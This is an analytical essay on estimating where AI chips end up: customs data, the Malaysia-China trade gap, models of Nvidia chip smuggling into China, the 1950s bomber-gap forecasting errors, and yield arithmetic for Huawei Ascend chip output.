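Shippers identify goods that cross a border with a code from the Harmonized System, a product list that nearly all countries share up to the sixth digit. Each country then publishes totals by code and trading partner, usually monthly, so the data are quick to follow. For example, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) have built a monthly series of AI-related imports that starts in January 2022.

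The customs code list has no code for AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia puts complete systems under 8471.50 and both AI accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. Heading 8471 covers all kinds of computers, and 8473 covers their parts. Tom's Hardware concluded that codes alone could not separate AI servers from cheap laptops in Taiwan's figures. Six-digit codes help a little because laptops have their own, 8471.30. But an ordinary web server can share a code with a server full of H100s, and a gaming card can share one with a single H100.

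Analysts also choose different customs codes. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 8542.31 (processors and controllers) as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $47.5 billion in the year starting February 2023, so most of those imports must have been other chips, such as processors for phones and PCs.

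Customs data also track products without regard to which company designed them. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that America's chip trade with Taiwan is roughly balanced. This looks odd because Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. Such balances mislead partly because a chip already mounted in a server is recorded as a computer when it crosses the border. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia never appears in American trade data, even though American export rules apply to it.

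Value per item can partly make up for vague customs codes. In June 2026 Malaysian officials seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth S$16.7 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That is about S$232,000 per server, far more than any laptop. Where a country publishes quantities as well as values, a jump in the average value strongly suggests that the shipments include AI servers. This works only if shippers declare their goods honestly, and in the Malaysian case they had declared the servers as "computer components".

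### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so analysts can track most of the world's supply from there. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz launched in October 2026, does this with customs records from around the world. It adds estimates of domestic production, which matter mainly for China because Huawei's chips can reach Chinese buyers without crossing a border.

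Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer.

何 adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If 18% of the chips provide 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere:

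(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

Export rules and weaker domestic chips both lower the average computing power of China's AI chips. A newspaper could truthfully report either that China has nearly a fifth of the world's AI chips or that it has a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

ChinaTalk's estimate gives a similar share. Excluding chips that Chinese companies use abroad, it is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. The two results are not independent, since ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's China-only chips and for Huawei.

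Customs data count a rack in Malaysia as Malaysian even if a Chinese company owns it. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes the separate explorer that Epoch AI uses to track ownership. A harder problem is that chips often cross several borders. Servers may go from Taiwan to Malaysia for assembly and then on to the United States, so adding up every country's imports would count them twice. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting each country's exports from its imports, but then any unrecorded export leaves chips counted in the wrong country.

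### The Malaysian gap

Every international shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in another's. Economists call a comparison of the two records *mirror statistics*. A large difference means that the two countries recorded the goods differently or that one did not record them at all.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of servers shipped from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of these imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a difference of $3.2 billion.

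Two innocent explanations for the gap, shipping costs and shipping delays, are easy to rule out. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually do not, but adding 10% for these costs would raise Malaysia's figure only to $0.66 billion. To close the gap, they would have to be more than five times the price of the servers. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January also cause mismatches, but over two years this could explain the gap only if billions of dollars' worth of servers had already been in transit when 2024 began.

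A better innocent explanation is that the two countries may mean different things by "from Malaysia". China generally lists imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country lists the destination it knows about. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, Malaysia correctly records an export to Singapore and China correctly records an import from Malaysia.

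Malaysia does build servers. According to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, in 2023. The American company Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there by the end of 2024, and can make up to 5,000 racks a month. Many servers have no AI chips, and China may buy those freely. Until April 2025 it could also buy servers with H20s. Chinese companies bought about $18 billion worth of H20s, and if less than a fifth of that value had arrived inside Malaysian-built servers, it would explain the gap without any smuggling. This is possible but seems unlikely, because China has large server makers that could install the chips at home, and Super Micro's factory started too late to explain much of 2024.

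Two other records would help test this explanation. If the servers went through distributors, Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong should be unusually high. If the servers contained H20s, China's imports should have dropped soon after Washington banned the chip.

Transit could also explain why the exports are missing, though not what the servers contained. Countries usually leave goods that pass through out of their trade statistics, so Malaysia could have no record of a server transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur. Smugglers can also use transit. In the June seizure, the paperwork listed Malaysia as a transit point, and the servers were due to go on to another place in Asia.

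The smuggling explanation fits the gap fairly well. A smuggler has reason to mislead Malaysian officials about what is leaving, but less reason to mislead Chinese officials about what is arriving, since American export controls are not Chinese law. That would produce the low recorded exports and high recorded imports in the data. Officials have also caught shippers making false declarations. Besides the June case, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported in October that Malaysia had intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components. Neither report names China as the destination, and the two shipments together are worth less than 1% of the gap.

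Malaysia began requiring permits for shipping American AI chips only in 2025, so for much of the period shippers had less to fear from telling Malaysian customs officers the truth. But a truthful record would still have been useful to American investigators.

At the end of November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte supplied better evidence that the route exists. Bloomberg had reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The company said it did not know how the server had reached China. One server proves very little about $3.2 billion, so Juniewicz's wording, that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, seems about right.

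Even if all of the missing $3.2 billion paid for smuggled AI servers, the total in H100e would depend on the type of chip. H100 servers cost around $35,000 per chip, so the money would buy about 91,000 H100e. Blackwell systems cost $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, but each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the same amount would buy 160,000 to 180,000 H100e. Smugglers probably charge more, which would lower both figures. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e.

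The gap therefore matters a lot for estimating smuggling but little for the national shares. Moving 180,000 H100e from Malaysia to China would raise China's share of the 20 million worldwide by less than one percentage point.

Mirror statistics may also become less useful. They depend on Chinese importers declaring servers honestly, and Beijing has since told its technology companies not to use Nvidia hardware at home. Importers who must also hide the goods from Chinese officials will misdeclare them at both ends, so the gap between export and import records will shrink while the smuggling continues.

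### Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia in 2025

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia caused alarm in spring 2025. Exports under customs codes that include AI hardware came to $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The monthly average had roughly quadrupled. The headline called the goods Nvidia GPUs, but customs codes do not record the brand, and the numbers came from a post on X that drew on Taiwanese government data.

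At least four explanations fit the rise, and each should leave different traces in later records:

- Buyers may have been rushing to beat a US export rule due on May 15, 2025. Shipments should then have fallen once the date passed, especially as the Trump administration dropped the rule that month.
- Companies were building data centers in Malaysia. Alibaba's cloud business opened its third there in July 2025. The chips would stay in the country, and the sites would draw power.
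- Factories in Johor were importing parts to build into servers. Malaysia's server exports to the rest of the world should then have risen a few months later.
- Traders may have been sending the goods on to China. Then the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records should have widened.

These explanations can all be partly true, but the dollar amounts limit the last one. Taiwan shipped about $11.3 billion of such goods to Malaysia between January 2024 and April 2025, while the whole Malaysian gap, which covers a longer period, is $3.2 billion. Even if every missing server came from Taiwan and contained AI chips, more than two thirds of the goods must have gone somewhere other than China, unless importers also hid them from Chinese customs.

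Records of individual shipments can show more than national totals because they name the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used them to trace diverted chips. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. This method would have missed shipments like those Malaysia seized in 2026, which listed servers as components.

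## Estimating smuggled chips

Analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips by extrapolating from the shipments that came to light and from the chips on sale in China. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which makes one estimate from chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from chips reaching buyers in China. The diversion estimate starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, and its median is about 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The resale estimate starts from the sellers of banned chips in China and gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

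At the low end, smuggled chips would provide about a fifth of the computing power inside China, and at the high end, more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined. These figures cover only chips physically moved into China. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad belong in a separate part of the national total, though people often group the two together. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the committee's chairman listing both smuggling and remote access as ways around the controls.

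### The known cases

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 H100e, nearly nine tenths of the total. The other ten range from six A100s that a student handled to 10,000 chips.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

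The guilty plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the other servers went there, reasoning that the company that bought them could not have stored or used so many. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the diverted servers.

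Converting those dollars into a number of chips adds another error. Epoch AI's figure of about 80,000 chips implies a price of $31,000 each, which is low for chips inside complete servers. At the server prices used earlier for the Malaysian trade gap, $35,000 per H100 and $44,000 to $49,000 per Blackwell chip, the same money would buy about 61,000 chips in an even mix of the two. That is 107,000 H100e, about a quarter less than the 141,000 in Epoch AI's list.

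The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, is that it imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online, citing a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its list, but allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

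Part of the gap may have innocent causes. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at least 17,544 chips arrived in Malaysia in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes those chips and Nvidia did its count before they arrived, the gap shrinks to about 32,000. Some chips could also be in other countries, serving Chinese customers remotely. They would then be part of the rental total, so counting them as smuggled would count them twice.

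Other details make Nvidia's inspections look less reliable. Two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. If Nvidia used the same count to check Megaspeed's inventory, it could have found every chip on its list and still missed 50,000 others.

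The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Both steps show that officials suspect diversion, but neither helps much in estimating the number of smuggled chips.

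Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China through smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But Huang also testified that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Nvidia now agrees with outside analysts that smuggling happens, but disagrees with many of them about Megaspeed, the second-largest case on the list.

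Smaller cases show that deliveries can fall far short of orders. In a case involving the company Hao Global, the defendant first agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million, according to The Wire China's report on the plea agreement. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that apparently reached China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which 400 A100s got through and law enforcement stopped two later shipments of newer chips. In another case, prosecutors allege an order for 750 servers worth $170 million and then one for 500 more, but both deals failed. Adding up the dollar amounts in headlines would have counted all of these orders in full.

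Public documents reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At $35,000 per chip, the two findings together come to about 430 chips, compared with 157,000 on Epoch AI's list. They are good evidence of who some of the buyers are, but not of how many chips are smuggled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, a single set of Chinese tax invoices shows that one company bought about 300 servers with banned chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, six times the value of the two C4ADS findings together.

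### Allowing for undetected smuggling

Epoch AI makes two corrections to the 282,000, and they pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some smuggling never comes to light:

T = K × a ÷ d

K is the 282,000 H100e in known cases, a is the share of those chips that reached China, and d is the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected.

At the midpoints of the ranges above, three quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips arrived, which reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, with a range of 61% to 94%. That leaves 153,000 chips, so a is about 0.54.

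Nobody has measured d for AI chips. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25%. It cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also learn about earlier shipments. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000, compared with the simulation's median of 530,000.

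The table shows how much the estimate depends on d. It includes both 80% and 60% because Epoch AI gives the top of its range for d as 80% in its main text and 60% in a footnote.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total with a = 0.54 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

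The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate could therefore account for almost all of that interval's width. The doubts about Megaspeed add less uncertainty. At a detection rate of 25%, the total would be about 430,000 if none of the missing chips reached China and 790,000 if all of them did.

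In 1961 the US Air Force blamed Soviet secrecy when analysts failed to confirm any launch sites outside the test range. Dividing confirmed smuggling cases by a detection rate also attributes missing evidence to concealment, but it is more disciplined because the estimate is zero if there are no confirmed cases, whatever the rate. Once there are a few, though, a low enough rate can justify almost any total.

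A single detection rate for all cases also seems wrong. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people, paperwork and warehouses than one that moves a few hundred chips, so investigators are probably more likely to find it. If they detect 60% of large-scale smuggling and 10% of the rest, then with the same allowances for false reports, the large schemes would total about 215,000 H100e and the small ones 240,000. The combined 455,000 is a quarter below the 610,000 that a uniform 25% detection rate gives, and more than half of it would be undetected smuggling.

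Newly discovered cases are hard to fit into this method. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested a California business owner whom they accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). At the Super Micro ratio of dollars to computing power, that is about 17,000 H100e. If the shipments date from 2024 and 2025, an analyst who adds them to K and keeps d at 25% raises the total by 68,000, before allowing for false reports. But the 25% may have already allowed for this scheme as an undetected one, in which case d should rise and the total should stay the same.

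The second treatment makes more sense for a case of ordinary size, because investigators tend to uncover smuggling long after it happens. A defense lawyer told Gerut that most export cases take years to develop. More cases from 2025 will probably become public in 2027 and later, even if Epoch AI's total is exactly right. Nvidia could eventually replace some of this guesswork with data. Huang told the senators that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps locate its chips.

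### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate doesn't need a detection rate because it starts with vendors in China, where selling the banned chips is not illegal and many sellers advertise. Epoch AI took the structure of the estimate from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year.

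For the number of vendors, Grunewald and Fist relied on a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024, which found about 70 sellers and made direct contact with 25 of them. They assumed that the true number could be half or double, and used a range of 38 to 150. For sales, they assumed 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor, or 204 to 12,000 a year. When a range covers such different sizes, the natural middle is the geometric mean, the square root of the low value times the high one:

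Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75

Chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565

The product is about 118,000 chips, compared with Grunewald and Fist's 2024 median of about 140,000. Their model also includes a 20% chance that a few cloud companies were diverting part of much larger orders at the same time, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. The 20% now looks low, because prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023.

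The weak part of the estimate is the sales figure per vendor. Grunewald and Fist found that news reports implied an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year instead of 118,000. They chose a higher figure because reporters had also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips and regular monthly orders in the hundreds. This is reasonable, since a few big sellers can make most of the sales in a market. But most of the estimate then depends on a handful of deals, some of which reporters know about only from the brokers involved, who have reasons to exaggerate.

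Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for servers with export-controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

This is close to the model's result, but it is a weak check. Only one of the platforms gave stock figures, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have advertised the same goods. The figure also covers only stock in December 2024, whereas the model estimates sales over a year. If sellers restocked several times a year, even half this stock would imply more than 140,000 sales.

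Epoch AI widened the range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 vendors, because fewer reports that year included a count. It also raised its upper bound on sales per vendor for April to July 2025, when the US government was blocking H20 exports to China. The Financial Times had reported that over $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one seller. Epoch AI assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters could find, and scaled up its estimate to account for the rest.

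### Monte Carlo simulation

Both estimates multiply or divide several uncertain numbers, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to find the range of results. A computer picks a random value for each input, with likely values coming up more often, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. ChinaTalk used 200,000 rounds for its own smuggling estimate. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is what remains after cutting off the lowest and highest 5%.

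Multiplying the number of vendors by their sales makes the results lopsided. With the CNAS inputs, the lowest values of both give about 8,000 chips, and the highest give 1.8 million. The middle estimate, 118,000, is much closer to the bottom than to the top. The random draws rarely land near both lows or both highs at once, so the 90% interval is narrower, but it still runs from about 17,000 to 772,000.

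The analyst also has to decide which inputs vary together. If the simulation draws sales separately for each of 75 vendors, high and low values mostly cancel out and the estimated range is too narrow. If it draws one average for all of them, the range is too wide. Epoch AI took an approach in between, combining a shock shared by the whole market with separate variation for each vendor. Simulation handles these correlations well, but it cannot improve the inputs, and the ranges for vendors, sales and detection are still the analysts' judgments.

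### Comparing the estimates

Epoch AI's comparison of the three models, in H100e, shows fairly similar medians inside very wide 90% intervals.

| Year | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

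Much of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each as one H100e. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, so Epoch AI converts its 2024 figure to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The two-year totals are closer when counted in chips, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk.

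ChinaTalk's range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its low end, 193,500, is the sum of the two years' low ends, and its high end is the sum of their high ends. Adding the ends gives a 90% interval only if the errors in the two years always go in the same direction. If the errors are partly independent, the 90% interval is narrower.

The median estimates have risen a lot as evidence came in. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. By June 2025, their median for 2024 was eleven times higher. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until news of the Super Micro indictment, when ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling and the median rose by 30% to 312,000. One indictment should not move an estimate that far if the model already gives enough weight to undiscovered schemes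 of that size, so ChinaTalk's earlier version probably gave them too little.

### Whether the two estimates are independent

Epoch AI uses the resale evidence to narrow its range, which works best if errors in the diversion and resale estimates have different causes. Five cases appear in both lists, but they total only about 9,000 chips. The larger overlap is harder to measure. Super Micro products came up repeatedly in the Financial Times report that Epoch AI used to set its ceiling on sales, and Epoch AI says it cannot tell how many of those servers are also in the indictment.

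Counting the same chips at both ends is fine in itself, because the two estimates are supposed to measure the same flow. But one bad report could raise both estimates. A broker who exaggerates sales to a journalist adds to the list of diverted chips and also makes the typical vendor look bigger.

The agreement between organizations is even weaker evidence. For 2024, ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales, so all three depend heavily on the same count of about 70 sellers. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both drew on the Super Micro case and the Financial Times report, so their medians would probably be similar even if those sources were badly wrong. Customs data, such as the gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures, are a different kind of source, but they cover only one route.

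Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on diversion. A weighted average of the two medians would be at most 615,000 H100e, but averaging the draws raises the median to 660,000 because they are skewed toward high values. It also narrows the range, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. If the two estimates always erred in the same direction, their low ends would be averaged together, as would their high ends, and the interval would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e instead of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

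## Estimating output from factory capacity

Chips that China makes for itself don't cross a border or have a foreign seller, so analysts usually estimate their number from the size of the factories that make them. American intelligence agencies used the same method with Soviet aircraft plants in the mid-1950s, and forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. It never had more than about 200, including those used as tankers.

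### The bomber gap

The alarm began at an air display in Moscow in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which relies here on the historian Lawrence Freedman, the Soviets flew the same ten or so M-4 jet bombers (called Bisons by Western forces) around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of an air force's planes are always under repair, analysts assumed that the Soviets could have up to 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a different account, in which a combined total of ten Bisons and Bears passed the stand six times. The Bear was a propeller-driven heavy bomber, and the Soviets showed the first three that summer.

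The trick inflated the count for less than a year. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) records that observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on April 26, 1956. By then the Soviets had as many Bisons as they had pretended to have. The display affected estimates of the pace of production for longer. A country with 20 to 40 new bombers in 1955 seemed to have a crash program, so analysts raised their forecasts for later years.

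Between sightings, CIA analysts estimated production from the record of American aircraft plants since the Second World War. A plant that starts on a new aircraft works slowly at first and speeds up as workers learn the job. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) relied increasingly on that record and described a "production acceleration curve" for new Soviet models. Its Bison figures rose smoothly, from 2 in 1954 to 25 in 1955, then 13 and 16 in the first two quarters of 1956, for a total of 56. But the estimated rate may have kept climbing after the real one slowed. According to a footnote, evidence that arrived too late to include indicated that the plant had possibly made fewer than 10 Bisons in the first half of 1956, instead of 29, and that the total was probably no more than about 35.

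CIA analysts also measured the plant itself. *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) estimated that the factory that built the Bison had 2.8 million square feet of floor space. Three quarters of this was roof area measured on German aerial photographs from September 1942. The analysts added 280,000 square feet for upper stories, based partly on the reports of former prisoners of war, and 420,000 for three new buildings photographed from the ground. They acknowledged that they did not know how the assembly hall was laid out or what the new buildings were for.

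Floor area limits how many large aircraft a plant can build at once. To estimate output, an analyst must also assume how many workers and parts the plant has and how much its government wants the aircraft. The Moscow plant was one of the five largest in the Soviet aircraft industry, yet a CIA report found that it averaged slightly fewer than two Bisons a month in 1960.

The agencies had expected far more. In January 1957 they forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational units by mid-1960. There were about 40 Bisons in mid-1956, so the plant would have had to make nearly ten a month for four years. That was a reasonable rate for a big factory, and it would not have surprised analysts who judged Soviet industry by the American example. According to TIME's *Airplane Slowdown*, American plants were making about six B-52s a month in early 1956, when Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised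 the goal from 17 a month to 20.

### Why the forecast outlasted the evidence

The first pictures from the U-2 spy plane contradicted the Air Force's claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers. U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between June 20 and July 10, 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War* reports that the photographs covered nine bases of the Soviet long-range air force and showed no Bisons at any of them. A force of 100 would probably have appeared at one of these bases, though the photographs did not prove that the factory was idle.

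Photo interpreters finished their first evaluation of these pictures by the end of August 1956, more than four months before the agencies forecast 800 bombers. The forecast was still in place in May 1957, when the board that produced the National Intelligence Estimates reviewed the numbers in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The board thought Soviet units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, while the agencies had forecast 90 and 130 for mid-1957. To reach 800 on schedule, the Soviets would have had to add nearly 20 heavy bombers a month for three years. The board agreed that this called the forecast into question but preferred to collect several more months of evidence before revising it.

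Less than two weeks later, the agencies explained why the count had so little effect on the forecast. In the CIA paper on deception, they wrote that any such forecast had to rest more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They argued that the Soviets needed a powerful force that could strike the United States, and would build bombers because nothing else could provide that force for some years. An error in the current count would change the figure for 1960 only slightly. The agencies offered this partly as reassurance that a Soviet hoax could not have distorted the forecast much, but it also meant that accurate evidence could not correct it much.

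The agencies could prove that Soviet industry was able to build many more heavy bombers. They assumed that the Soviets needed these bombers, and treated that assumption as proof that they would build them. The former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, blames the error on thin information and mistaken assumptions about Soviet "requirements". The agencies made a similar mistake about tankers, which could have refueled shorter-range bombers on the way to America. As late as 1956 they expected 350 to 400 tankers by 1960 or 1961, but the Soviets acquired about 70.

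The agencies had judged the aircraft industry's capacity fairly well but were wrong about what it was building. The CIA estimated that the industry had built about 640 Badgers by July 1956. The Badger was a medium bomber that could reach North America only on a one-way flight, and it was much better suited to targets in Europe and Asia. Garthoff notes that from 1954 to 1957 the agencies underestimated the medium bomber force while overestimating the heavy one.

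The forecasts for 1960 then fell quickly. John Eisenhower compared two of them for his father's White House staff in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

| Forecast | Soviet heavy bombers expected in 1960 |
|---|---|
| January 1957 | 800 |
| NIE 11-4-57 | 400–600, including tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 | 100–200, including tankers |
| Most the Soviets ever fielded (Garthoff) | 150, plus 50 tankers |

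In 1958 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had probably decided against a rapid buildup with the existing models. A 1954 forecast, made before the air display, had also been close to the truth. The agencies then expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, and the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Three more years of analysis made the forecast worse, because analysts projected output from a misleading sign of Soviet haste, using a production curve from American factories. In 1957 Wilson said that intelligence had overestimated Soviet production, and he cut the planned rate for the B-52 from 20 a month to 15. By then attention was moving to missiles, and the agencies were about to make the same mistake with them.

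### From wafers to chips

Chip output follows from factory capacity by a longer calculation, but each step is explicit:

C = W × n × Y ÷ k × P

W is the number of wafers a factory starts each month, n is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, Y is the share of dies that work, k is the number of dies in each chip, and P is the share of finished packages that work.

The number of dies per wafer depends on the area of the die, A. A common approximation for a 300 mm wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's and subtracts an allowance for incomplete dies at the edge:

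n ≈ π × 300² ÷ (4 × A) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × A)

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses dies of about 665 square millimeters, so a wafer holds about 106 − 26 = 80 of them. If the factory starts 10,000 wafers a month, they hold 800,000 dies. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the exponential yield formula gives e^(−0.1 × 6.65), or 51%, which leaves about 411,000 good dies. Each chip needs two dies, so these make about 206,000 pairs. If 75% of packages work, the factory produces about 154,000 chips a month. Doubling the defect rate to 0.2 lowers the die yield to 26% and the output to about 79,000 chips a month.

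The dies in the newer Ascend 950 measure about 400 square millimeters, and about 143 fit on a wafer. The table gives the monthly output from 10,000 wafers for both chips and adds the defect rate of 0.26 implied by Epoch AI's phone-chip example.

| Defects per cm² | 910C die yield | 910C chips | 950 die yield | 950 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 154,000 | 67% | 359,000 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 79,000 | 45% | 241,000 |
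| 0.26 | 18% | 53,000 | 35% | 189,000 |

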